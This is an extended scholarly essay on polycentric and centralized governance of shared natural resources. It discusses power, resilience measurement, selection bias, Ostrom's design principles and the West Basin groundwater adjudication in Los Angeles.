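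The state can threaten to impose a solution if the users fail to agree. Suppose nine of the ten farmers agree to give up the extra day of pumping. The tenth gains $42 by staying out. But if the state will impose a cap unless all ten sign, and the cap would cost each farm $60 more than the agreement, the tenth farmer loses $60 by refusing, so the state may never have to impose it.

A central authority can also provide fairly neutral information, which is useful in a dispute because each side tends to believe the facts that suit it. It can give the parties a place to negotiate agreements that are easy to reach and enforceable, and it can help monitor compliance and punish those who break them.

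In *States, social capital and cooperation*, Anthony and Campbell (2011) had found similar support in Ostrom's 1990 book, *Governing the Commons*. Water users near Los Angeles agreed to limit their pumping during a lawsuit in which the judge might have imposed harsher terms. By contrast, self-governance failed in fisheries in Turkey, Sri Lanka and Nova Scotia when the state would not enforce the users' rules. In Sri Lanka, the state sent organizers into villages where farmers had failed to manage their irrigation together, and the farmers gradually came to trust one another and set up better institutions. Anthony and Campbell point out that Ostrom described the state's help in her cases but gave it little place in her theory, which treated the state mainly as a predator in search of revenue.

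Mansbridge's four roles support a strong state within a polycentric system but not centralized governance, because none of them requires the state to write the pumping rules. But Los Angeles does not prove that users manage well without the state. The threat to impose a solution works only if the state is strong enough to carry it out, and a state that strong may impose its own solution even when the users have a better one. If an industry has captured the state, users may accept a bad agreement to avoid something worse.

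### Evidence that would weaken the case

The argument from spillovers would be much weaker if central rules rarely changed what the riskiest users did, or if independent authorities stopped cross-border harms just as often through treaties, contracts and courts. Researchers would have to count the harms that occurred, because a strict law may not make a lake any safer. Minimum standards would be a poor reason for central control if most places ignored them, or if they regularly prevented towns from adopting stricter rules.

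The argument from speed would suffer if centralized governments acted sooner but lost as much water, forest or fish as polycentric ones, perhaps because they more often chose the wrong measure. The argument from scale would be weaker if local bodies that pooled their data estimated stocks as accurately as a central agency at a similar cost. Clear responsibility would matter little if voters under a single agency were no more likely to remove officials who let a resource decline. Mansbridge's argument would be weaker if user groups did equally well where the state was absent or too weak to threaten anyone.

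The case for central authority is also hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any failure on a government that lacked money, staff or political will. Researchers can test it more fairly using Brazil's federal enforcement against forest clearing and the interventions in California and Australia's Murray-Darling Basin, if they include the cost of building government capacity, the years before governments acted and what happened when their commitment faded.

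## The case that power, capacity and fit matter more than form

Some scholars think the number of decision centers matters less than who controls them, what money and staff they have, and whether their powers reach the causes of the problem. Supporters of polycentric governance and of central authority both place great importance on the number.

Suppose five bodies govern an aquifer. Each might supply a fifth of the budget, or one might supply 80% and the other four 5% each. The organization chart is the same either way, but in the second case the four small bodies can do little that the large one refuses to fund. Economists measure such concentration by squaring the shares and dividing 1 by their sum. Equal shares give 1/(5 × 0.2²) = 5. The unequal shares give 1/(0.8² + 4 × 0.05²), or about 1.5, so the money is about as concentrated as it would be among one and a half equal bodies. Money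 is only one source of power, though, since a body with no budget could stop the other four if it held a veto.

Capacity can matter just as much. The ten farmers each gain $42 from an extra day of pumping, so a $100 fine deters them only if inspectors catch more than 42% of violations. If one part-time inspector catches only a third, the expected fine is about $33, so the extra day is still profitable. Merging the three towns or adding a fourth authority doesn't change this unless somebody pays for more inspections. *Expanding narratives of governance constraints to improve coral reef conservation* describes a similar problem, in which conservationists have promoted marine protected areas without asking whether anyone could run them.

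Fit is a separate matter again. Even with a larger budget, Pasadena could not have controlled the causes of its smog alone.

### Design, pragmatic and framing power

*Mitigation and adaptation in polycentric systems* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2017) reviewed research on forests, coasts, cities and water. It found that scholars had studied the networks among authorities much more closely than the power relations within them, and proposed three kinds of power to look for. *The black box of power in polycentric environmental governance* (Morrison, Adger and colleagues, 2019) developed the idea and applied it to three long-running cases.

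Power by design is formal authority to make rules, raise taxes and hand out money. The European Union used this power when it adopted the Water Framework Directive, which requires member states to bring their waters into good condition through river basin plans updated every six years. Researchers can find this power in statutes and budgets.

Pragmatic power is influence over what happens to a rule in practice. Officials and users exercise it when they interpret, monitor or quietly ignore a rule. In Brazil, members of river basin committees may represent a given sector, such as industry or farming, for only two years, so that nobody builds up too much influence. Some well-connected members stay on by arranging to represent a different sector each time their term ends. They crowd out other people, but they also remember what the committee did five years ago, which new members do not.

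Unequal power can help a resource as well as harm it. One kind is framing power, the ability to define a problem and decide which answers to it are reasonable, often before anyone votes. Brazilian water experts have some framing power because they control climate forecasts and other technical information. In the dry northeast, they have used it to promote cautious water management that favors ecosystems and to restrain economic and political interests on the committees.

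The 2017 review's categories of power overlap. In the 1980s, legal experts in California's state agencies read the state's coastal law as allowing seawalls to protect existing buildings, and engineered defenses now line roughly 12% of the coast. The review classes this legal reading as framing power, but it also counts the interpretation of rules as pragmatic power. Measuring how much of each kind of power a regime contains would require sharper definitions.

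### A dispersed program on state land

REDD+ is an international effort to reduce emissions from deforestation and forest degradation in developing countries. Its original innovation was to pay people on the condition that they keep the forest standing. Participants include United Nations bodies, the World Bank, national governments, conservation groups, carbon traders and villages. Scholars generally describe it as polycentric.

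Morrison and colleagues argued in 2017 that REDD+ operates within established hierarchies, in which central governments control forest policy and the state owns the forest land. Like a users' group that an agency can overrule, a village that runs its own project is not a separate center if the ministry can reassign the land at will.

The 2019 article finds the other kinds of power in REDD+ too. National governments, local elites and foreign "carbon entrepreneurs" have bypassed safeguards for indigenous communities and exploited insecure land rights to capture the benefits. Organizations in Washington, Geneva and London set objectives, choose target regions and allocate money. In Indonesia, powerful organizations control the flow of information between levels of government, partly because others can't afford to take part at every level. But weaker groups have some pragmatic power, and local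 nonprofits have used the program to seek more secure land rights for indigenous people.

Results have been modest. Sunderlin, Sills and colleagues (2015) found in *REDD+ at a critical juncture* that six of the initiatives in their sample had closed, four no longer used the REDD+ label and only four were selling carbon credits. Fewer than half considered conditional payments their most important activity. The researchers credited the polycentric approach with encouraging innovation and learning, but concluded that REDD+ would not work as originally conceived without a binding international agreement.

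It is hard to say which form of governance these results count against. If ministries hold the decisive power, centralized governance is at least partly responsible for the disappointments. But the lack of an international agreement, unlike a hidden hierarchy, suggests that the program had too little authority at the top.

### The Great Barrier Reef

The Great Barrier Reef regime covers about 348,000 square kilometers off Queensland, Australia. In *Evolving polycentric governance of the Great Barrier Reef* (2017), Tiffany Morrison of James Cook University studied how the reef's governance changed from 1975 onward, separately examining the regime's structure, its political and economic context, and its effectiveness. *Building blocks of polycentric governance* (Morrison, Bodin and colleagues, 2023) lists the main evidence as 231 official documents, 32 interviews and observations from seven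 meetings.

The Great Barrier Reef's governance structure took decades to build. In the 1970s, national law created the marine park and an authority to run it, and in 1979 the national and Queensland governments agreed to work together. UNESCO added the reef to its World Heritage list in 1981. Further state and international arrangements followed for water, land and the coast. In 2004, after years of public consultation, the authority rezoned the park, and the new plan won 19 awards. By 2011 the regime was dense, stable and internationally admired.

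However, Morrison found at least ten types of change from 2005 onward that affected how well the regime worked. Some amounted to "drift", in which a regime stays the same while its surroundings change. For example, a mining and population boom put more demands on the agencies, but their core funding did not keep up with costs. Other changes threatened "conversion", in which a regime comes to serve new goals.

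*The Great Barrier Reef's safety net is becoming more complex* (Morrison, 2017) gives examples of decline in the regime that governs the reef. Queensland repealed laws on coasts and catchments in 2013, and the national government repealed climate legislation in 2014. Under a 2012 policy, developers offset the damage they do by paying into a fund for improving water quality. The department that approves the developments also oversees the fund. Morrison found no evidence of corruption but considered this a conflict of interest. Meanwhile, governments kept announcing new plans, programs and funds, so anyone who judged the regime by counting its parts would have missed the decline.

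UNESCO, the outside center, had some effect. In 2014 it was considering whether to list the reef as "in danger". The Australian government produced a long-term plan, and in 2015 UNESCO held off on the listing. But the government also influenced UNESCO, persuading it in 2016 to remove the reef from a draft report on climate change and World Heritage sites.

The 2023 study looked more closely at coordination by mapping the regime as a network of organizations, the forums where they made decisions, and the issues at stake. The researchers counted how often 17 small patterns of links appeared in 1980, the 2000s and 2015, and compared the counts with those from 10,000 random networks. In both 1980 and 2015, organizations in the same forum worked together more than chance would predict, but by 2015 they seldom coordinated across forums. For example, UNESCO's World Heritage Committee was handling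 coastal development while a forum of national and state ministers handled biodiversity, although one plainly affects the other. The researchers concluded that participation and specialization had improved but that the regime had become less able to resolve conflicts and adapt to new problems.

This complicates the claim that the form stayed polycentric while effectiveness changed, which holds if form means the number of bodies and the formal ties among them. Vincent Ostrom and his co-authors in 1961 also included whether the centers take account of one another. By that definition, the form changed too, and the reef was moving toward fragmented governance. The network study is also a limited test because it includes only two forums, and the researchers checked their results partly against Morrison's earlier work, so it isn't independent confirmation.

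Control did not become more dispersed either. The national environment minister gained more oversight of the marine park authority in the mid-2000s. Morrison and colleagues treat the authority as a participant rather than a decision-making forum because ministers constrain its powers, and they see the same constraint in how it handled a report on coral bleaching before the 2022 federal election.

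By 2020 the reef had bleached three times in five years. Local governance could not have prevented the ocean warming that causes bleaching, so the condition of the coral is a poor measure of the regime's performance. A fairer measure is what the regime did about threats it could reduce. *Protection of coral reef fish delivers ecosystem-critical biocontrol of coral-eating starfish* (2025) used computer models to estimate what would have happened without the 2004 zoning and the fishing rules. Predatory fish would have declined, and by 2030 the rate of starfish outbreaks would be 40% rather than 12%. Coral would cover 20% of the reef rather than 26%.

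These are simulations, but they suggest that old rules kept protecting the reef while the regime around them weakened. The effectiveness that Morrison assessed can evidently differ for years from the ecological effect of particular rules. The protection isn't permanent, however, since similar losses followed when the modelers removed the rules in 2026.

### No single blueprint

In *Going beyond panaceas*, Ostrom, Janssen and Anderies (2007) use "panacea" to mean a blueprint for one type of governance that people apply to every environmental problem. Their examples are government ownership, privatization and community property. They warned that scholars facing great uncertainty are tempted to build simple models of people and nature and deduce general solutions from them.

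Elinor Ostrom's *A diagnostic approach for going beyond panaceas* (2007) proposes starting with the particular case and examining how the resource system (say, a stretch of coast), the resource units it produces (the fish), the users and the governance system interact. Suppose two harbors have the same fishers and the same rules, but one is beside a clam bed and the other is on a tuna migration route. Clams left alone by the first harbor will still be there next year, whereas another country's fishers may catch the tuna that the second leaves alone. Rules that protect the clams will therefore do little for the tuna, and counting decision centers would not reveal this difference.

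The effects of specific policies also vary by place. *Ten facts about land systems for sustainability* notes that more intensive farming can reduce the clearing of natural habitat in some places but has rebound effects in others, for instance where higher yields make it profitable to clear more land.

The argument applies to polycentric governance as much as to its rivals, but the claim that outcomes depend on circumstances is not itself a theory. In *Moving beyond panaceas*, Ostrom and Cox (2010) expanded the diagnostic approach to include several tiers of variables. More variables also give researchers more ways to explain away a failure, so they need to specify in advance what depends on what.

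Morrison and colleagues suggested in 2019 that highly decentralized polycentric governance might suit established problems where people agree on the solution and power is fairly even, such as pollution from a known pipe. A more centralized version might suit newer problems with less agreement and very unequal power, such as climate change. This is only a conjecture, but researchers could test it.

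### Are polycentric regimes any worse?

Centralized regimes also concentrate power, and do so openly. The finding that one ministry dominates REDD+ is therefore no reason to give it more control. The 2017 review says only that polycentric governance is "as vulnerable" to inequalities of power as other forms, and the 2019 article assumes that all governance involves such inequalities. Local control does not guarantee equality either, since small pumpers lost out near Los Angeles and elites have captured some community forests.

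A stronger criticism is that polycentric systems hide power better than centralized ones. Morrison and colleagues argue that the complexity of polycentric systems makes dominance hard to see, and the reef is a plausible example. Yet a single ministry can also hide things, and it has fewer rivals with a reason to expose them. Morrison could reconstruct the reef's decline partly because regional, state, national and international bodies had each published audits, reviews and reports. The reef shows both effects, so this one case cannot settle whether polycentric systems conceal more than they reveal.

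None of these works compares the concentration of power in matched centralized and polycentric regimes. Scholars describe REDD+, the European water directive and the reef as polycentric, so there is no centralized group for comparison. Morrison and colleagues cite Sovacool's finding that successful energy and climate programs in Denmark, Brazil, Bangladesh and China had a central state willing to tax, regulate and invest. But we cannot learn from successes alone how often such states fail.

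A fair comparison of polycentric and centralized regimes would measure power the same way in both, for example by recording how often decisions went against the richest user. Researchers would also have to record each regime's money and staff, since a well-funded ministry and five councils with almost no money differ in funding as well as in the number of decision-making centers.

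## What a study must show before it can support a claim about resilience

Two researchers can study the same aquifer after the same drought and disagree about whether its governance was resilient, because they measured different things. One might record how much water is left on the day of the visit. Another might ask experts how well the authorities can adapt, or compare water levels before, during and after the drought.

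DeCaro, Schlager and Frimpong Boamah (2025), in *The State-reinforced self-governance framework*, draw on earlier work to distinguish three meanings of resilience. It can be a rate (how well a system resists a disturbance and how fast it recovers), a process (the steps people take to improve their capacity to adapt), or a property of people and nature together (their ability to move to a new and desirable state). They also warn that the capacity to transform a system does not guarantee that anyone will transform it or that the result will be resilient, because people make mistakes and have limited influence over nature.

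### Two valleys after a drought

Suppose three water districts govern the aquifer in North Valley, sharing data and taking disputes to a common court, while a single state agency governs the one in South Valley. Both valleys have a two-year drought. Five years after it ends, a researcher puts together these figures, with water levels as a percentage of a full aquifer.

| | North Valley (polycentric) | South Valley (centralized) | Which looks better? |
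|---|---|---|---|
| Level before the drought | 70% | 90% | |
| Level when the drought ended | 60% | 60% | |
| Level five years later | 69% | 72% | South |
| Experts' score for adaptive capacity | 8 out of 10 | 5 out of 10 | North |
| Share of the loss regained | 90% (9 of 10 points) | 40% (12 of 30 points) | North |
| Speed of recovery | 1.8 points a year | 2.4 points a year | South |

Someone who visited only once, at the end, would prefer South Valley because it has more water, but it also started with more, perhaps because of its geology. The experts prefer North Valley. The two measures of recovery also favor different valleys, because South Valley is refilling faster but had much more to refill. Although all the figures are accurate, a researcher who chooses the measure after seeing them can make either regime look more resilient.

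If three of the ten points in an expert score are for having several authorities at different levels, North Valley earns them before any drought begins, so the score can't be evidence that having several authorities helps. Behnke's "resilience resources" have the same circularity. Experts may also give higher scores to authorities they already know came through a drought well, so it is safer to record the scores before the drought and check them against what happens.

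Other scholars measure whether the institution survives. In *Common Resources and Institutional Sustainability*, Agrawal (2002) uses sustainability on the commons mainly to mean the durability of institutions. He explains that few studies measure their outcomes rigorously, so a stricter definition would make them hard to compare. But an agency can last for a century while its aquifer shrinks every year, and users who replace a failing committee with a better one may be adapting well.

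### What an adequate test needs

A test of resilience needs a baseline, and a single earlier measurement may not be enough to set one. Suppose South Valley's water level had also been falling by 3 points a year before the drought. At that rate, it would have dropped from 90% to 69% over the next seven years even without the drought. At 72%, the aquifer is above that trend and has more than made up for the drought, although it has much less water than it used to. The long decline may well be a failure of governance, but it doesn't show that the aquifer failed to recover from the drought.

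The researcher must also establish when the shock occurred and how severe it was in each place. If South Valley's rainfall shortfall was three times as large, its larger loss may have nothing to do with the agency. Resilience can also depend on the type of shock. Baldwin and colleagues cite a comparative study by Villamayor-Tomas that found polycentric governance adapted better to changes in water conditions than to changes in energy prices. A regime can therefore be resilient to drought but do badly when the price of electricity for its pumps doubles.

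A study needs a comparison regime because rain refills aquifers no matter who governs them. If a nearby valley with similar rock, crops and rainfall but a different regime also regained 90% of its loss, North Valley's districts may deserve little credit. Good comparisons are hard to find, partly because governments don't choose regimes at random. If a state takes over only the aquifers in the worst condition, central control will look harmful even where it helps.

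Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, describe a study by Agrawal and Chhatre of 95 community-managed forests in India, which found that forests with guards tended to be in worse condition. Agrawal and Chhatre concluded that villagers were more likely to hire guards when their forests were already in poor condition. Comparisons of farmer-run and agency-run irrigation in Nepal raise similar doubts about cause and effect. Forest researchers have tried to address such doubts by matching similar places or assigning programs at random.

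Finally, the record has to be long enough to include a shock and the recovery from it. Suppose a severe drought has a 5% chance of starting in any given year. A two-year study has about a 10% chance of including the start of one, and a ten-year study has a 40% chance. Researchers would need 45 years for a 90% chance, plus several more to watch the recovery. They can save time by using old records or by studying many places that suffered a drought on a known date. But if they pick only places already famous for surviving a drought, they will find resilience however those places are governed.

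### An audit of 179 articles

Baldwin and colleagues checked how far the research on polycentric governance meets standards like these. They searched an academic database for articles published between 2006 and 2020, added others from five journals, and removed theoretical papers, predictive models, book chapters and conference proceedings. This left 179 empirical articles. Some used polycentric governance only to frame the subject or as a policy recommendation, so the reviewers closely analyzed only 112.

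The reviewers had hoped to compare cases systematically by recording the causes and outcomes each article examined. Many articles were unclear about both, and only 33 contained explicit hypotheses or propositions, so the reviewers had to rely on the findings the authors emphasized in their discussions and conclusions. Single case studies were the most common design, and for a small but significant number of articles the reviewers couldn't identify any clear design or method.

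Most of the 179 articles covered two years or less. In that time, researchers may be able to find out whether authorities share data or whether residents trust them, but they will rarely see a resource suffer a shock and recover.

About half the studies in the sample assessed how polycentric governance related to outcomes or performance, which they often defined as adaptive capacity, resilience or sustainable resource use. As the two valleys show, these measures can give opposite rankings. Baldwin and colleagues cite 15 articles as finding that polycentric arrangements can improve sustainable use or adaptive capacity, although the improvement was sometimes partial or depended on effective coordination. They cite six that found such arrangements ineffective, maladaptive or harmful to others. Seven articles from the global South raised concerns that polycentric reforms may weaken or displace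 the authority of local users. Carlisle and Gruby's article on Palau is among both the 15 and the seven.

The findings on particular advantages and disadvantages were also mixed.

| | Findings for polycentric governance | Findings against it |
|---|---|---|
| Local fit | At least three studies found that it fully or partly allowed users to make locally suitable rules | Some reforms displaced local or traditional authorities |
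| Learning | Nearly a dozen found opportunities to experiment and learn | At least five warned that experimentation is not automatic |
| Shocks and ecological change | Several found better adaptation where authorities coordinated | Dispersed authority without coordination was not adaptive |
| Transaction costs | Some found savings from combining technical and local knowledge | At least a dozen found higher costs |
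| Accountability | | At least eight found it weak |
| Marginalized groups | | At least seven found that they could be excluded |
| Powerful interests | At least two suggested that it can help prevent capture | At least four found that it can be vulnerable to manipulation |

Adding up the columns would not settle the argument, because an article on one town would count as much as an article on 50 river basins, and two of the articles that found greater public acceptance concern the same Swiss dam. Authors also find more of what they look for, so if few of them ask whether a regime excluded poor users, a count of seven may greatly understate the problem.

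None of the articles directly examined whether successful adjustments accumulate over the long term and give people more options for solving later problems. This claim is close to the center of the case for polycentric governance, and a two-year study is poorly suited to testing it.

The few longer studies are more informative. Barnett and Anderies compared how two lobster fisheries changed over time. In Maine, fishers could revise the rules based on their results. In Nova Scotia, where this feedback was weaker, the governance system declined. Biddle and Baehler followed two water systems over several decades and found that political elites could reshape institutions for better or worse. Both studies have a comparison and a long record, which most of the literature lacks. But each covers only two cases, so it is hard to rule out other differences between the places as explanations.

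Even a perfect review of this literature couldn't show how often centralized systems would have done better than polycentric ones, though it could show that polycentric systems sometimes work and sometimes don't. Baldwin and colleagues searched for work that used the terms "polycentric governance" or "polycentricity", so they would usually have missed a study of a successful fisheries ministry that didn't use either term.

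The reviewers also noticed that articles often mentioned contextual factors, such as funding or local politics, only to explain afterwards why polycentric governance had performed badly. These explanations may be correct, but they were untested.

### Which cases reach print

Baldwin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample reflects the cases scholars found interesting rather than all the cases that exist. Agrawal observes that researchers who write single case studies tend to choose successes. This selection bias can be large even if every study is accurate.

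Suppose a country has 1,000 shared resources, and governance succeeds for 400 of them and fails for 600. Scholars write up half of the successes (200 cases) but only a tenth of the failures (60 cases). Successes then make up 77% of the 260 published cases, although the true success rate is 40%.

If a share *p* of all regimes succeed, and scholars write up a share *s* of the successes and a share *f* of the failures, the published success rate is *ps*/(*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*). A reader can't work out *p* from the published rate without some idea of the ratio of *s* to *f*, which is hard to estimate because nobody keeps a register of unstudied failures.

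Selection can also favor failures, because a village that limits its catch year after year may attract less attention than a fishery that collapses. If scholars wrote up a tenth of the successes and half of the failures, the published success rate in the same country would be 12%. Ostrom writes in *Reformulating the Commons* that the deforestation of the tropics and the collapse of the California sardine fishery convinced many scholars that resource users were trapped in a tragedy.

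Selective reporting can distort comparisons less than it distorts success rates. Suppose 500 of the 1,000 regimes are polycentric and 500 are centralized, and scholars again write up half of the successes and a tenth of the failures.

| | Actual successes | Actual failures | Published successes | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polycentric | 250 | 250 | 125 | 25 |
| Centralized | 150 | 350 | 75 | 35 |

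The published success rates, 83% for polycentric regimes and 68% for centralized ones, are far higher than the true rates of 50% and 30%. The true odds of success, meaning the number of successes for each failure, are 1 for polycentric regimes and about 0.43 for centralized ones, so the polycentric odds are 2.33 times as high. The published odds are 5 and about 2.14, however, and their ratio is still 2.33. Epidemiologists rely on the same arithmetic when they compare patients who have a rare disease with people who don't.

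The ratio is right only if scholars are equally likely to write up a given outcome under either type of regime. If centralized failures are twice as likely to be published, the literature will contain 70 of them instead of 35, and the published ratio will double to 4.67. Scholars who entered the field because they disliked central planning might well find its failures more interesting, and scholars who distrust local politics might notice more failures of local government. A reviewer who collects both successes and failures therefore still has to ask how the cases in each group were selected.

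### The commons that lasted

Elinor Ostrom studied long-lasting commons, some of them centuries old. Some institutions would survive that long by luck. If 1,000 villages each had a commons with a 1% chance of collapsing every year, regardless of its rules, about 134 of the commons would still exist after 200 years (0.99²⁰⁰ is about 0.134). A researcher who visited only those villages might find that they shared a church, a language and a system of fines, and might wrongly credit the fines for the commons' survival.

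To find out whether a feature shared by successful communities matters, a researcher has to know how common it was among those that failed. In the cases from Cox and colleagues with enough information, 27 of 31 successful communities (87%) had nested tiers of organization, Ostrom's eighth design principle, but so did 13 of the 20 failures (65%). The evidence for the principle is therefore weaker than the successes alone suggest.

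One good answer to the charge of survivorship bias against Ostrom is that Ostrom (1990) also examined fragile and failed institutions. Agrawal confirms that the 14 cases behind the design principles varied in their success. The sample was small and not random, but because it included failures, the evidence could have contradicted her.

The other answer is that she was trying to refute the claim that users can't escape overuse by themselves. One well-documented village that has governed its own pasture for centuries is enough to do that, even if the village isn't typical.

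This second answer is sound, but supporters of polycentric governance can't use it to defend a claim about resilience. They claim that several authorities tend to govern a resource more resiliently than a central authority would. Scholars can't establish that tendency by collecting more cases which show only that several authorities can sometimes govern a resource together, since few people now doubt that.

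### More conditions than cases

Even with a representative sample, researchers would still have to work out what caused the successes. In his 2002 chapter, Agrawal compared three influential books on the commons. Robert Wade had studied 31 villages in South India and listed 14 conditions that help people manage a commons. By Agrawal's count, Ostrom's eight principles contain ten conditions, and Jean-Marie Baland and Jean-Philippe Platteau had named 12. Removing duplicates from these 36 leaves 24 conditions.

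Agrawal thought all three books paid too little attention to the resource itself and to outside pressures such as markets, population growth and new technology. Adding these brought the list to 33 conditions, and he suspected the real number might be closer to 40. Yet even the best-known studies usually had only 15 to 30 cases.

Suppose a fishery with a small group of fishers and a stock that stays put does well, while one with a large group and a migrating stock does badly. We can't tell from these two cases whether group size or fish migration made the difference. A third fishery with a small group and a migrating stock would help, but only if it resembled the others in everything else that matters.

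Thirty-three conditions, each either present or absent, can combine in about 8.6 billion ways. Researchers don't need an example of every combination, but they do need to allow for conditions that change one another's effects, and there are 528 pairs. For example, Agrawal suggests that clear boundaries may help where a resource is predictable and its users stay in one place, while herders who follow unreliable rain may need more flexible boundaries. A study that averaged the two groups might find that boundaries have no effect.

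Agrawal's *Common Property Institutions and Sustainable Governance of Resources* (2001) calls the search for lists of conditions a "flawed and impossibly costly research task". He suggests choosing cases that differ in the condition of interest but match in the others, and testing causes one link at a time. In one chain he proposed, small groups lead to greater dependence among members, which leads to clearer boundaries and then to durable institutions. After comparing a few cases to see which links hold, researchers could use much larger samples to measure how strong each link is. Qualitative comparative analysis, which researchers have applied to river basins, is another way to look for combinations of conditions, but it also becomes unreliable when there are too many conditions for the number of cases.

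Having several levels of authority is only one of the conditions on Agrawal's list. If polycentric regimes are also richer, smaller or better connected, a study that leaves out those conditions may mistake the effects of wealth or size for effects of polycentric governance.

### Testing the design principles

Cox and colleagues give the most thorough response to these worries that uses existing cases. Their published review, a revision of an earlier report on 112 studies, covers 91 studies and 77 individual cases. They scored each study from 1 (highly unsupportive of Ostrom's principles) to 5 (highly supportive), and the average was 3.73. Empirical studies were clearly more favorable than abstract critiques, which averaged 2.33.

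The case data are more informative because they include failures. The reviewers recorded whether each principle was present and whether the community had succeeded. The table shows four of the results.

| Principle | Success rate where present | Success rate where absent |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors are users or answer to them | 27 of 28 (96%) | 2 of 10 (20%) |
| Everyone knows who may use the resource | 31 of 39 (79%) | 2 of 24 (8%) |
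| The government recognizes users' right to make rules | 28 of 41 (68%) | 3 of 10 (30%) |
| Several nested tiers govern the resource | 27 of 40 (68%) | 4 of 11 (36%) |

Accountable monitors are very strongly associated with success. Nested tiers, the principle most closely related to polycentric governance, have the weakest statistical support. If tiers made no difference, chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about 6.5% of the time, just above the usual 5% threshold. Communities with tiers succeeded almost twice as often, but only 11 cases lacked tiers, so it's hard to tell from the data whether tiers have a moderate benefit or none.

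Several features of the review limit its use as evidence about resilience. It counted a case as a success if the case's author reported successful long-term environmental management, whether or not the community had been through a drought, a war or a collapse in prices. When the reviewers' impressions differed from an author's statements, they followed the author, which limited their own bias but left the results open to the author's. Many authors also didn't mention every principle, so only 51 of the 77 cases had enough information about nested tiers.

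One coding rule let the reviewers enter the same community twice. If a community had managed its forest well for generations but struggled after a timber market arrived, they could count it as both a historical case and a modern one. This made sense for testing the principles, but it splits the sequence that someone studying resilience would want to follow, from the years before the shock to the community's response and its eventual recovery or failure.

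Cox and colleagues concluded that the principles are well supported but probabilistic, meaning that they improve a community's chances of success without guaranteeing it. They were unsure whether the principles apply to larger systems, which include most of the regimes people call polycentric, because they had not formally analyzed any system larger than a community.

### Going back to the cases

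Studying cases that depart from the average result can be as useful as calculating the average. *An Iterative Approach to Case Study Analysis* (Barnett et al., 2016) started from nine cases that appeared to contradict the expectation that the design principles make success more likely. Large comparisons are often missing data, and they lose information when long descriptions are reduced to numbers. For example, researchers might code a community as having graduated sanctions because its written rules include them, even though nobody has paid a fine in 20 years. Rereading the original account can show whether the principle failed or the researchers miscoded the case.

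A researcher who spends a year in one valley can often learn why farmers cut their pumping, but not whether farmers elsewhere would do the same, while a survey of 200 valleys may reveal a pattern without explaining it. *Bridging the Qualitative-Quantitative Divide* (Poteete and Ostrom, 2005) discusses how to build large databases from detailed qualitative work, and *Working Together* (Poteete, Janssen and Ostrom, 2010) examines the advantages and difficulties of combining several methods. Ostrom criticized the "my method is better than yours" attitude in the social sciences as destructive (ASU News, *Book encourages research collaboration across specialties*).

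For North and South Valley, this might mean laboratory experiments on whether people share water better when they can talk, interviews about who cut pumping during the drought and why, and a comparison of water records from 50 other aquifers that suffered the same drought. Each method would make up for some of the weaknesses of the others. In the experiments, researchers could assign the rules at random, but participants would not lose their farms if they made a mistake. The interviews would cover real losses, but people might misremember their reasons. The water records would be more objective but might not show who had obeyed the rules.

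Such progress has been slow. *Knowledge and Questions After 15 Years of Research* (Stern, Dietz and colleagues, 2002) concluded that the study of commons had matured considerably since 1985 but still could not offer managers detailed guidance. Combining methods also helps less when they all draw on the same cases. If a case study, a statistical review and a computer model all rely on the same 30 famous villages, they may share the same errors, so their agreement adds little support.

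## Groundwater under Los Angeles

West Basin, an aquifer under 170 square miles of coastal Los Angeles County, is the founding case for the claim that many local bodies can save a shared resource. Elinor Ostrom's doctoral dissertation, *Public Entrepreneurship* (1965), follows its water users from 1945 to 1963. William Blomquist's *Dividing the Waters* (1992) extends the account to the early 1990s and compares West Basin with seven other basins in southern California. The two studies cover decades and include a failure, which is rare in research on polycentric governance.

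### Seawater in the wells

In 1905, fresh water still flowed underground from West Basin into the Pacific. By 1912 an electric company had abandoned a well near the coast because it was drawing salt water. Pumping kept growing, and by the early 1950s users took more than 90,000 acre-feet a year while only about 25,000 acre-feet of fresh water flowed into the basin. (An acre-foot covers an acre to a depth of one foot and supplies a household of five for about a year.) Seawater made up much of the shortfall. Between 1950 and 1956 the salt water advanced about 1,100 feet inland each year.

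The damage was uneven, which made agreement harder. Coastal cities were losing wells to salt, but inland cities mostly noticed having to pump from slightly deeper. In 1942, Manhattan Beach's city engineer invited other cities to discuss the salt, and none responded.

In 1946, twenty cities, oil companies and water companies formed the West Basin Water Association. Members reported their own pumping, and the association used those figures to set each member's dues and votes. Reporting too little reduced a member's votes and reporting too much raised its dues, so members reported fairly honestly without anyone inspecting their wells.

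The members wanted imported water first, because they doubted that anyone would pump less without a substitute. The Metropolitan Water District, a regional wholesaler, could bring it from the Colorado River if residents formed a local district and paid taxes. Voters rejected the plan in January 1947, mainly because inland cities saw it as a tax to help the coast. The organizers then redrew the boundaries to leave those cities out and won the next vote by eight to one. Deliveries began in 1949, and by the end of 1953 the inland cities had joined.

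### A lawsuit and a settlement

Three pumpers had meanwhile sued the others in 1945. They wanted an adjudication, a court process that fixes each pumper's right to groundwater and appoints a watermaster to oversee compliance. The judge asked state engineers to find out how much water the basin had and who was using it. In 1952 the engineers recommended cutting pumping by two-thirds, to 30,000 acre-feet a year.

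This alarmed the largest users, who negotiated a cut of 25% instead. Their agreement would take effect only if the holders of 70% of the pumping rights signed it, so nobody had to give up water while most of the others kept pumping as before. By the time the judge approved it in February 1955, holders of more than 80% of the rights had signed. A year later the water table had risen by 5 to 15 feet in the southern parts of the basin.

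The case took 19 years to resolve. In 1957 the judge discovered that he owned stock in one of the parties and had to withdraw, and his orders lapsed until a successor reinstated them. The final judgment in 1961 gave 99 parties rights to a total of 64,064 acre-feet a year, let them sell or lease those rights, and made the state water department the watermaster. The inland city of Hawthorne refused to sign and appealed, but lost in 1964.

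The settlement drew on an earlier case in nearby Raymond Basin, where a court had cut everyone's pumping by the same proportion. Users in Central Basin, next to West Basin, realized that a court would base their future rights on their past pumping, so they pumped as much as they could use. As supporters of polycentric governance expect, neighbors learn from one another's rules, but they may also learn to exploit them.

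### Why the cut was not enough

The judgment still allowed pumping at about twice the natural rate of replenishment. West Basin gets nearly all its natural fresh water through underground flow from Central Basin, and that flow depends on the water level being higher in Central Basin. As the judgment helped West Basin's water level recover while Central Basin's declined, the flow shrank, and by 1958 it had reversed in some places. West Basin's users were buying expensive imported water while some of the groundwater they saved flowed to their neighbors in Central Basin.

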